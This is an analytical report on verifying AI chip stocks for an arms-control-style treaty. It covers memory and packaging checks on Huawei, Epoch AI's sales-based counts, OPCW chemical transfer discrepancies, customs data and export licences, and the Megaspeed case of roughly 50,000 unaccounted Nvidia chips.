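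The first figure comes from CSIS and the others from Patel and colleagues. The limit set by lithography machines, which print the circuits, is so high that it would hardly constrain a false declaration. Until early 2025, SMIC could not use all of these machines for AI chips because it was short of American tools for other steps, such as etching and inspection. According to CSIS's sources, it then obtained such tools from two other Chinese firms, SiEn and Pensun, and from Huawei's plant in Dongguan. SiEn and Pensun had told their American suppliers that they would make only less advanced chips. As with Sophgo, the sellers' records were accurate about the number of items but wrong about who used them. Inspectors should therefore add up tool sales for the whole country before relying on any one factory's share.

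Packaging is probably the weakest check. Chip packaging is an established strength of Chinese industry, as Epoch AI notes, with large firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian. Inspectors could estimate capacity by multiplying the number of machines on a packaging line by their hourly output. But firms can move capacity between products, and all the production records would be in China.

Memory is the best of these checks for chips made so far, because so much of it came from abroad. Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million foreign stacks, according to Patel and colleagues, and SMIC couldn't alter Samsung's sales records as it could its own yield figures. Suppose China declared that Huawei had made only 600,000 910Cs and nothing else that used this memory. With a packaging yield of 80%, those chips would have used 6 million stacks. China would have to show inspectors the other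 7 million in storage, in other companies' chips or in scrap.

The memory figures can also help estimate the disputed number of TSMC dies. Each 910B die uses four memory stacks, so 2.9 million dies would need 11.6 million stacks, while 2 million would need 8 million. The 13 million stacks fit the higher estimate better. This isn't proof, since some of the memory went to other companies and Huawei may have bought extra for dies from SMIC.

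Epoch AI has estimated how many memory stacks Huawei had left at the start of 2026 by subtracting the number it used from the number it received. The estimate assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 7.6 million, including losses in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million were enough for about 280,000 910Cs. This result is sensitive to the assumptions because it is a fairly small difference between two large numbers. If Huawei received 90% of the stacks, the remainder would be enough for about 410,000 910Cs.

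Smuggling makes the balance less certain. Patel and colleagues say CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. Epoch AI estimates the amount of HBM from unusual jumps in the two companies' monthly revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Including this HBM adds about 150,000 910Cs to the estimate for 2026.

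Huawei has also found a way around the memory limit. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, half of them a version of the Ascend 950 that probably uses slower, more plentiful memory instead of HBM. Epoch AI expects Chinese-made HBM to support only about 240,000 chips, close to the 300,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast for the whole year. Their forecast for memory may have been about right, but they doubted that slower memory would suit the leading AI models. An inspector who treated 300,000 as a ceiling would rule out the other 1.2 million chips that Epoch AI expects.

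The check will also weaken as China makes more of its own memory. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. By then the most important memory records would be in China too. Samsung's ledger would remain useful for chips made up to about 2026, so an agreement that began soon could use it to check a large part of China's first declaration.

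## Vendor sales: Epoch AI's count of the world's AI chips

Like Samsung, the companies that sell finished AI chips keep their sales ledgers private, so outsiders have to build a world total from what these companies tell their investors. Epoch AI's database is the most thorough public attempt. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current edition covers chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. Their cumulative sales come to about 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly half of them from 2025. Designers outside the database, such as Intel and Meta, probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

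### From revenue to chips

For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's quarterly revenue from computing products, which came to $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. It subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, then uses management's remarks on earnings calls to divide the rest among chip types. Dividing by an average price gives a number of chips:

chips of one type = computing revenue × hardware share × that type's share ÷ average price

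Sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls, are fairly simple to estimate. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in spring 2025. Epoch AI assumes that buyers paid between $10,000 and $13,000 per chip that year, which gives between 354,000 and 460,000 chips. The revenue is known, so the uncertainty of about 106,000 chips comes from the price.

The revenue is uncertain for most other chips too. Nvidia doesn't separate H100 sales from those of the H200, which has more memory and costs more, so Epoch AI groups them as Hopper, Nvidia's name for the generation. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of that revenue pays for other components. By one estimate, a server with eight H100s costs 38% more than the eight chips alone. Most buyers get their servers from firms such as Dell and Supermicro, so the average effect is smaller,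 and Epoch AI allows for it by widening its price ranges.

To combine these uncertainties, Epoch AI repeats the calculation many times, drawing each price and share at random from its range. It reports the median result with the 5th and 95th percentiles. For the third quarter of 2024, it estimates 791,000 Hopper chips, with a range from 676,000 to 930,000.

Google doesn't disclose how many of its TPUs it buys, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025, of which Epoch AI attributes roughly $12 billion to TPUs. There is no public price either. Epoch AI adds up the cost of the die, memory, packaging and other parts, then allows for Broadcom's profit:

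price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. By this method, the TPUv7 costs Google about $12,000 and the older v6e about $4,100, so $12 billion would buy 1 million TPUv7s or 2.9 million v6es. The assumed mix of chips affects the estimate of computing capacity even more than the chip count. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a revision in January that raised the number of TPUs by 5% but their combined capacity by 36%.

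Cambricon's chips are much easier to count because its annual report gives units. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI treats about 7,000 of them as small chips for other uses. Cambricon made 127,673 chips that year, roughly 10,000 more than it sold. If those 10,000 are in a warehouse, a treaty would probably require China to declare them, but an inspector who looked only at sales would miss them. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates into ranges that it calls "relatively unprincipled" in its table.

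### Two checks against company figures

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million of the newer Blackwells outside China. He counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell packages. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period. Its combined total is only 2% below Nvidia's because its high Hopper count partly offsets its low Blackwell count. But each Blackwell package has the computing capacity of about 2.5 H100s, so the model's total capacity is about 850,000 H100-equivalents below what Nvidia's figures imply.

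The close match on Hoppers is weaker evidence than it looks. Fixing a bug in Epoch AI's code pushed its Hopper estimate above Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions, which brought the estimate back to almost where it had been. Using a company disclosure this way is sensible, but the disclosure is then no longer an independent test of the model.

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, mainly from the size of two large data centres and assumptions about their share of the total. In a note in its table, Epoch AI said it was relatively confident that the number was above 2 million. In February Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and Epoch AI adopted that figure. The original estimate was too high by 1.1 million chips, or about 740,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI now gives the data-centre calculation a 90% range of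 1.3 to 2.7 million, which only just includes the actual number.

The error is systematic in both cases. If the assumed price of a chip is 10% too high, for example, every quarter's count will be too low.

### From chips to owners

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data describes how it divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has said that a handful of large cloud companies provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each company's share. In January 2025, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft and 9.3% to Meta. Epoch AI adjusts these shares to fit both the companies' reported spending on equipment and Nvidia's statements. For 2025, it raised its estimate of Meta's share of data-centre revenue from 11% to 13%, because Meta's spending was growing fast and a fixed 11% would have implied that a shrinking portion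 of it went to Nvidia.

The largest customers also pay less per chip, so they get more chips for their money than their share of revenue suggests. If they make up a share *h* of the market and receive a discount *d*, Epoch AI multiplies their chips by:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

With half the market and a 10% discount, this adds about 5.6%.

Epoch AI uses different evidence for other owners. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, it uses the capacity of the company's two large data centres near Memphis. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed that it had 250,000 at the end of 2024 and has since reported its electrical capacity every quarter. From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had 520,000 chips at the end of 2025, with a narrow range of 507,000 to 534,000. Epoch AI assigns the Nvidia models designed for China, and all of Huawei's chips, to Chinese customers as a group.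 It assigns TPUs to Google, but this will soon be inaccurate because the AI developer Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth for itself. It puts the remaining chips in a category called "Other".

In April, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies had just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips.

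According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the ownership data assign rented chips to the cloud company rather than to the developer renting them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, which owns very little hardware, was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents (range 1.25 to 2.19 million) at the end of 2025. The ownership data also don't include which country the chips are in.

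Oracle, an American company, rents computing power from a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Epoch AI's method would credit the cluster's chips to Oracle, while ChinaTalk includes them in its estimate of the computing power available to China. An inspector checking declarations based on location would expect to find them on Malaysia's list. ChinaTalk's estimate totals 2.8 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1 million are in data centres abroad. If the inspector compared China's declaration with that total, more than a third would appear to be missing even if China had hidden nothing.

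### Are a million chips unaccounted for?

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. By their count, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to an owning company. Another 1.12 million belong to China, and 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. They expect further work could trace much of the last two groups, which would leave "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

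They call these units chips, but the figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents. The total matches Epoch AI's figure for capacity, and the number for China is far too small to be a count of chips. By ChinaTalk's figures, China's legal imports and Huawei's output total about 3.2 million chips, with a capacity of 1.16 million H100-equivalents. The 20.2 million is therefore in the same unit as the 15 million Epoch AI published in January. The increase presumably reflects later sales and revised estimates.

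A plausible guess is that nobody outside the industry could name the owners of a million H100-equivalents. CoreWeave had about 852,000 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Tesla had reported 120,000 that September. If the 3.36 million still includes both companies, removing them leaves about 2.4 million. Much of the rest probably belongs to dozens of smaller cloud companies, including many that foreign governments have encouraged to build data centres in their own countries. National laboratories and ordinary businesses also have some.

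These chips are untraced only in that Epoch AI can't tell from public sources who has them. A university that bought 64 H100s would fall into "Other" even if it had announced the purchase on its website. Its supplier and accountants would know about the chips, and its electricity company probably would too. No state has left these chips off a declaration. Inspectors also haven't verified who holds the 15.7 million traced units.

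The estimate is also a small difference between large, uncertain numbers. The range for Google's TPUs alone, 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, is wider than the supposed remainder. Delivery times add to the uncertainty. Vendors record a sale when they hand the hardware to their immediate customer, often a company that builds servers. In 2025 they sold over 10 million H100-equivalents, so a five-week delay before the chips reached their final owners would put about a million in transit at any moment.

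The million also fails as an upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, because an owner could build one from traced chips. Epoch AI has located only about 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for large facilities. The other 17 million H100-equivalents have no identified site, and most of them belong to well-known companies. If a government ordered one of those companies to move 200,000 chips to a secret building, the ownership data wouldn't change, because the company would still own them.

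The largest hidden cluster is probably much smaller than a million H100-equivalents. The untraced chips have many owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 100,000 would be difficult to conceal in one place. But that argument depends on buildings and power supplies, and the sales data add little to it.

### What China has bought legally

A balance for one state needs national figures. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data to estimate how many AI chips China has legally bought from foreign companies:

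| Chip | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 600 |
| AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 22,000 |

The total is over 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 395,000 to 570,000. The H20 makes up about three quarters of the chips but half of the capacity.

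ChinaTalk has more confidence in this estimate than in its others because the sellers are public companies, but Epoch AI calculates the chip numbers from revenue. AMD disclosed $390 million of MI308X sales to China in 2025, and Epoch AI divided that by an assumed price of $12,000 to get 32,500 chips. Epoch AI also assigns chips to China by model, which causes small errors. For example, Nvidia sold about $500 million of H20s, perhaps 44,000 chips, to a customer outside China, but Epoch AI's method counts them in China's total.

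The range is 175,000 H100-equivalents wide. ChinaTalk attributes most of it to the A100, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and outsiders have to guess China's share. But the A100 contributes only 62,000 H100-equivalents, so it can't explain the whole range. In Epoch AI's table, the quarterly figures for the H20 could be about 23% too high or 30% too low. If a wrong price causes the same error in every quarter, the H20 accounts for more than 100,000 of the 175,000.

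In a normal distribution, the width of a 90% range equals 3.29 standard deviations, the same multiple that gives the detectable loss at a nuclear plant. An inspector who relied on ChinaTalk's estimate could therefore expect to notice if China left out 175,000 H100-equivalents of legal purchases, but might well miss a smaller omission. This threshold is approximate because the range is lopsided and rests partly on judgement.

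The estimate also leaves out H200s. According to Epoch AI, shipments to China under the new US licences had not begun by January 2026. One H200 has the computing power of nearly seven H20s, so any large deliveries since then would put the estimate out of date.

### China's own total

China publishes a figure for its national computing capacity, which was 1,882 exaflops in April 2026. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article cited a government speech that put China's AI computing at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. The 18% difference could be a few months' growth, or the figures could cover different equipment.

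As quoted, neither figure comes with a list of chips or a numerical precision, and the precision alone changes the result by a factor of two. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second but only half as many 16-bit operations:

| Published capacity | H100s needed if the figure is 8-bit | H100s needed if it is 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,590 exaflops | 800,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1,882 exaflops | 950,000 | 1.9 million |

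ChinaTalk's estimates for legal imports and Chinese-made chips add up to about 1.36 million H100-equivalents. If China's reported 1,882 exaflops are 8-bit, its total is about 410,000 H100-equivalents below that estimate, and an inspector might suspect it of hiding chips. If they are 16-bit, its total is about 540,000 above the estimate, and the more likely explanation is that the outside estimates are too low or incomplete.

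The 16-bit reading seems more likely. Epoch AI notes that people usually quote the speed of Huawei's chips in 16-bit operations, and that no 8-bit figure has been published for the Ascend 910C. An official adding up Chinese specifications would probably use the published figures. But the total might include ordinary processors or gaming cards, or leave out chips that are not yet running.

The official figure therefore can't be used to test completeness, though it does suggest that the outside estimates are roughly the right size. It also can't be converted into a number of chips, because 1,882 exaflops at 16-bit precision could mean 5.9 million Ascend 910Bs or 2.4 million 910Cs. A treaty that let states declare a total in exaflops would have the same problem.

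A second calculation is weak evidence for ChinaTalk's wider total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, which also covers smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. ChinaTalk started from the computing power that Chinese AI models need, which gave a minimum of 558,000. It then reached the same 2.8 million by assuming that only 20% of the country's chips are in use at a time. Assuming 40% would have given 1.4 million.

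### What the vendors' own records would add

Nvidia's invoices should show the type and number of chips in each sale, the date and the buyer. With them, an inspector wouldn't have to assume a price or a mix of products, which would remove the uncertainty of 106,000 H20s in one quarter. The invoices would also separate chips sold alone from chips in servers. Stock records would cover what the vendor hasn't yet delivered. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales.

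Invoices are less helpful for finding out where the chips went, because Nvidia sells many of them to server makers. Its annual report describes its figures for the customers behind those firms as "an estimation". About 20% of its revenue in the past year came from companies headquartered in Taiwan, but Nvidia believes that 76% of the data-centre part of this revenue came from end customers in the United States and Europe. An inspector who read only the invoices would look for those chips in the wrong country. To find them, the inspector would also need the server makers' delivery records, which would have to list the same serial numbers as Nvidia's.

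A treaty that made states responsible for chips their companies rent abroad would also require the cloud companies' customer records. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers how much of their computing power serves companies based in China, and none would say.

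## Export and import records: chemical transfers and customs data on AI chips

When a chip crosses a border, the exporting and importing states both record it, so an inspecting body could check the importer's declaration against the exporter's record. This works well only if honest states usually record the same shipment the same way. In the chemical trade, where states have compared such records for years, most of the larger entries don't match.

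### Chemical transfers that fail to match

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states, which declare their trade in chemicals from three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemical weapons and closely related chemicals. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with ordinary industrial uses that could also be used to make weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares the declarations of exporting and importing states.

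For Schedules 2 and 3, states add up a year's trade in each chemical with each partner, so a "transfer" in the statistics is a yearly total. The figures for 2019 come from the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), and the later ones from annual reports by the OPCW (2024) and the OPCW (2025):

| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | Mismatched | Share of those above the threshold |
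|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% |
| 2022 | 1,679 | 835 | 592 | 71% |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% |

The OPCW counts a discrepancy only if the exporting and importing countries' figures differ by more than 30 tonnes for a Schedule 3 chemical, or 1 tonne for most Schedule 2 chemicals in commercial trade. For a few Schedule 2 chemicals that are more dangerous, the limit is 100 kilograms or 1 kilogram.

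A fixed tolerance is proportionally looser for small flows than for large ones. A 30-tonne tolerance is 0.3% of a 10,000-tonne trade, but it also means the OPCW won't flag a transfer that one state declares as 59 tonnes and the other as 30. The tolerance applies to each partner separately, so a state could leave out 29 tonnes from each of ten suppliers, 290 tonnes in total, without being flagged. If a chip treaty allowed a difference of 500 chips per partner, a state with 20 suppliers could hide 10,000, so the treaty would also need a limit on the total.

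The records for Schedule 1 chemicals are much better. Both states reported 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023 and nine of the ten in 2022. Both governments have to notify the OPCW of each transfer in advance, much as the MIRI draft would require 14 days' notice for chips. The comparison somewhat overstates the quality of the Schedule 1 records, because there are so few transfers and the OPCW says only that both states reported them, not that the quantities agreed. It still suggests that states should report shipments individually.

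### How one shipment gets two numbers

OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists drafting errors among the most frequent causes of transfer discrepancies. For example, someone may enter litres instead of kilograms, or write "1,500 tonnes", which means one and a half tonnes in some countries and fifteen hundred in others.

Timing is another common cause of discrepancies. If a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter declares it in one year and the importer in the next. The two declarations then differ in both years, but the differences cancel when inspectors add the years together, as errors in closing stock do at a nuclear plant.

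States also apply different thresholds. They don't have to declare a mixture that contains 30% or less of a Schedule 3 chemical, or of most traded Schedule 2 chemicals, but they may set a lower national limit. In the OPCW's example, an exporting state with a 10% limit declares 25.8 tonnes of a chemical, while an importing state with a 30% limit declares 21 tonnes for the same trade. Some states also wrongly apply the weight threshold to each company instead of to the national total, so they miss small traders whose sales add up to a declarable amount.

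Mixtures can also create discrepancies even when both sides have measured correctly. One flame retardant consists of two listed chemicals and has its own registry number. If the exporter declares 58 tonnes of the mixture and the importer declares 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes of its ingredients, the comparison shows three discrepancies, although the ingredients add up to 58 tonnes and nothing is missing. A server with eight AI chips could cause the same confusion if the exporter declared one server and the importer declared eight chips.

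The other state's declaration may be wrong too. An exporter sometimes names the country a shipment passed through instead of its destination. Goods in a free port may never pass through customs, so the government there may not know about them. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), importers sometimes declare the country that sent the invoice instead of the one that sent the goods. The importer's figures then don't match either country's, even though its total imports are correct.

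A 70% mismatch rate doesn't mean that national totals are anywhere near 70% wrong, because the rate is a share of transfers, not tonnes, and some errors cancel when inspectors add up all of a state's partners. An inspector filling in the "imports" line of a chip balance should therefore compare the totals as well as each pair.

Better definitions haven't eliminated mismatches between states' declarations of chemical transfers. Member states agreed on common meanings of "import" and "export" in 2008, partly because, according to the WTO, they had no shared understanding of either term. The guidelines tell states to declare the physical movement of a chemical, whatever customs procedure applies. More than a decade later, declarations for about 70% of the larger transfers still didn't match.

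### Letters, record checks and unexplained differences

The OPCW writes annually to every state with discrepancies and lists them. The state first checks its own declaration and compares the letter with earlier ones, since a December shipment may explain a gap from the year before. It then checks government records and customs data and consults the companies involved. If the discrepancy is still unexplained, it contacts the other state. Finally, it reports what it found and corrects its declaration if necessary.

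Each discrepancy has a unique key, so two governments can discuss it by email without naming the chemical or the trading partner. But some states cannot legally share the details of a transfer and can offer only hints, such as the port of entry or an approximate date. A state may also check its records, find no error and report the cause as "not identified".

The annual statistics appear to count discrepancies before this process, so the number left unexplained afterward may be much smaller. But the process is slow. Only 76 of the 102 states that submitted declarations in 2024 met the deadline, and a discrepancy caused by a year-end shipment can be identified as such only when the next year's figures arrive. That delay is tolerable for routine industrial chemicals, but for chips it would give a state a year or more to use whatever it had hidden.

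### Customs codes that mix AI chips with other goods

Without a treaty, inspectors would have to start with ordinary customs data. Nearly all trading states classify goods with the Harmonized System, a shared set of six-digit codes. States can add digits of their own, but these don't necessarily match across a border. An AI chip can travel under several of the codes:

| Form | Usual code | Other goods under the same code |
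|---|---|---|
| Bare die or packaged processor | 8542.31 | Processors for phones, cars and household appliances |
| Accelerator board | 8473.30 or 8471.80 | Computer parts, or graphics and sound cards |
| Server | Often 8471.50 | Ordinary servers and desktop computers |

Chemical inspectors have a similar problem, because two Schedule 3 chemicals share code 2922.17 and officials who rely on customs data may confuse them.

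Prices help identify AI servers, but mostly in records of individual shipments. Suppose a state imports 10,000 ordinary servers at $5,000 each and 1,000 AI servers at $275,000 each. The published statistics might show only 11,000 units worth $325 million, or about $29,500 each. A shipment of 11,000 fairly good servers with no AI chips could produce the same figures. Governments hold the individual shipment records but usually keep them confidential.

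Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for surges in a region's chip imports. They write that a surge far above the known needs of its declared facilities "would indicate non-compliance". This claim is too strong, because the region could be a trading hub that re-exports most of the chips, or a distributor there could be stockpiling. They also class customs analysis as a method that governments can use without the suspected state's cooperation. This is true of the exporters' records, but the suspected state controls its own. Wasil and colleagues note that a state could evade the method by making chips at home or using older ones.

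### Counting the same chip three times

Chips often cross more than one border before anybody uses them. Suppose a foundry in Taiwan sends 1,000 dies to Malaysia for packaging. The packaged chips go to Mexico, where a factory builds them into 125 servers and ships these to a data centre in Texas. Malaysia, Mexico and the United States each record an import, so anyone adding up the world's imports would count 3,000 chips.

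A balance for one state should avoid this, because the state subtracts what it exports. But the state has to count imports and exports in the same unit. Mexico's customs records show 1,000 processors coming in under one code and 125 servers going out under another. If inspectors balance each code separately, Mexico seems to have kept 1,000 processors.

Converting everything to dollars doesn't fix the problem. If each chip costs $25,000, Mexico imports 1,000 chips for $25 million. At the 38% markup estimated for H100 servers, the 125 servers built from them are worth $34.5 million when exported. Dividing that by the price of a chip gives 1,380, so Mexico appears to have exported 380 more chips than it imported.

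Double counting can also happen within a state. The OPCW's handbook warns that a trader and its customer may both report the same import to their government.

### Comparing a pair of states

Economists use the term "mirror statistics" for a comparison of one state's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports. In a hypothetical example, Taiwan records exports of 2,000 AI servers to Malaysia in a year, and Malaysia records imports of 1,400 from Taiwan. With eight chips in each server, the gap is 4,800 chips.

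Inspectors with access to each shipment's papers find that 250 of the servers were in transit at the end of the year and 200 were in a free zone that Malaysia's statistics left out. Malaysia recorded another 100 as coming from Mexico, where a factory had assembled them. Importers commonly record where goods were made, while exporters record where they are going. That leaves 50 servers, or 400 chips, unexplained.

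Inspectors with only the published totals would have to treat all 4,800 as potentially missing. They also couldn't compare values directly, because import values usually include freight and insurance, which export values usually leave out.

If an exporter records shipping more chips than the importer records receiving, inspectors testing for completeness should provisionally use the exporter's figure. A state that wants to hide chips has a reason to record too few imports, and its supplier usually has no reason to exaggerate exports. When the importer's figure is higher, the goods more likely came through a third state.

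### Nvidia's bills to Singapore

Company accounts can send an inspector to the wrong country, just as an invoice can mislead a chemical importer. Voronoi (2025), a data-graphics site, gives Nvidia's revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 by the place where it billed its customers. Nvidia later switched to the location of customers' headquarters, and Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) restates the same year on that basis:

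| Place | By billing address | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | Included in "other" |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

Singapore was Nvidia's second-largest market when sales were counted by billing address. When the same sales were counted by customer headquarters, Singapore accounted for at most the $4.4 billion listed under "other". China's total was $7.9 billion higher by headquarters than by billing address, apparently because Chinese companies had paid for at least that much through offices elsewhere.

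Neither column shows where the goods went. Nvidia said customers use Singapore for centralized invoicing and shipments there were less than 2% of its revenue. In February 2025 a Singaporean minister put physical deliveries there at under 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA’s Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025). That would be at most about $1.3 billion for the year, compared with $23.7 billion billed to Singapore.

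If an inspector converted both figures into chips at an assumed average price of $25,000, the bills would imply about 950,000 chips in Singapore and the deliveries at most 52,000. Singapore would then seem to be hiding about 900,000 chips, simply because customers receive their invoices there. The bills actually cover fewer chips, since the revenue includes other products. Wccftech, a hardware news site, points out that several makers of gaming cards have operations in Singapore.

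Inspectors can't tell from billing data whether every chip billed there went to a lawful buyer. They would need the delivery address for each order.

### What export licences add

A US export licence application lists the buyer, any intermediaries, the final recipient and the end user, along with the end user's intended use of the goods and their export-control classification. Advanced AI chips are classified under 3A090 and computers that contain them under 4A090, so these classifications separate AI hardware from other electronics far better than customs codes do. American exporters also enter the classification and the final recipient on customs filings for licensed goods, but the importing state's form may include neither.

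An export licence permits a shipment but doesn't show that it took place. A company licensed to export 10,000 chips may send only 6,000, spread the shipments over several years or cancel the order. Exports to many countries need no licence. An inspector would have to match each licence with the shipments made under it and find other records for exports that didn't need one.

The application may also name a false end user. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) recommends that exporters search corporate filings for hidden owners and compare the declared use with the customer's actual business. These checks help before a sale but don't monitor the chips afterwards. Avellar also notes that locating chips by signal delays would reveal little while they were in transit or in a warehouse. Trade records are most useful during that period.

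BIS, which handles US licences, may struggle to do much more itself. Avellar describes the agency's budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated, and therefore favors methods that companies or accredited auditors could carry out.

### A form for chip transfers

A treaty could avoid many of the chemical regime's discrepancies by making both states complete one record for each shipment. The form would need at least these entries:

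| Entry | Problem it would address |
|---|---|
| A shared shipment number, issued before dispatch | Matching the two states' records |
| The model and serial number of every chip, including those inside servers | Broad customs codes and double counting |
| The states of dispatch, transit and final destination, with the billing address listed separately | Confusion over the trading partner |
| Dates of dispatch and arrival | Shipments in transit at the end of a year |
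| Confirmation of receipt, with the serial numbers that arrived | Free ports and lost shipments |

The OPCW assigns its key after finding a discrepancy. If a number were assigned in advance, a shipment would stay open in the database until the receiving state confirmed it. If 1,000 chips left and only 992 arrived, inspectors would know within days which eight to ask about. They would not need a tolerance like the 30 tonnes allowed for chemicals.

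An electronic filing system would work only if governments adopted it. By the end of 2024, only 66 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's 193 member states had registered users for the OPCW's secure exchange system. A chip treaty should probably make electronic filing compulsory. It should also set one confidentiality level for the declaration form, because the OPCW has found that some states classify their trade data so highly that they can't easily discuss a discrepancy.

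A false confirmation would be harder to deal with. The receiving state could confirm 1,000 serial numbers when the crates contained 900 chips, or an exporter could leave chips off the form with the buyer's help. Both sides' records would then match, so inspectors would need to open some crates and compare the exporter's forms with the manufacturer's list of serial numbers. Even a truthful receipt shows only that the chips arrived, and their owner could move them the next day.

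## Chips missing after delivery: Megaspeed and the smuggling estimates

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that installs Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres and rents them to customers such as the Chinese technology group Alibaba. In December 2025, Bloomberg compared the number of chips Megaspeed had imported with the number Nvidia had found at Megaspeed's sites. Few such comparisons have been published for real chip owners.

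Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China, quotes two Bloomberg figures on Megaspeed. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. The import figure comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, according to Thairath Online. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs".

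| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, 2023 | 0 |
| Imports | at least 136,000 |
| Exports, resale and scrap | unknown |
| Stock found by Nvidia | about 86,000 |
| Unaccounted for | about 50,000 |

A new company has no old stock, so this balance avoids the main problem with a state's first declaration. But the gap should be zero for countable items such as chips, and it is 37% of the imports.

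### What could explain the gap

A difference in counting units is unlikely to explain the gap, though it could produce the reported numbers. More than half of the imported chips were Blackwells, which have two dies each. If the import figure counted dies and Nvidia's figure counted packages, 50,000 Blackwells and 36,000 older chips would appear as 136,000 in the first and 86,000 in the second, with nothing missing. But dividing $4.6 billion by 136,000 gives about $34,000 per chip, close to the $31,000 implied by Epoch AI's figures for another large case, while dividing it by 86,000 gives more than $53,000.

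Delivery timing is a better innocent explanation for the gap. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that hardware kept arriving. At $34,000 per chip, $787 million would buy about 23,000 chips, nearly half the gap. If they arrived shortly before Nvidia's count, many could still have been in warehouses. The late imports also show that a vendor's own sales list may not stop a customer from getting chips. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through intermediaries, who may still supply a customer Nvidia has cut off.

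Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that some chips delivered to Megaspeed had not been installed. According to Malaysiakini's *Nvidia*, a Malay-language account of the hearing, he said Nvidia's staff had the impression Megaspeed didn't want them to inspect some of the boxes of chips. Nvidia's top lawyer then put Megaspeed on the list. Uninstalled chips are an innocent explanation for the missing ones only if somebody can open the boxes and check. At this price, 50,000 chips are worth $1.7 billion, which is a lot of money to leave idle for long.

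Statements from data-centre operators give a second reason for suspicion. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites a Bloomberg report that Nvidia gave US officials a list of eight data-centre operators it had visited, and that two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. An operator might not know who owns the machines in a hall it has leased out. But if Nvidia's count of 86,000 included servers at those two sites, the verified stock could be even smaller than Bloomberg reported.

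### The replies and what followed

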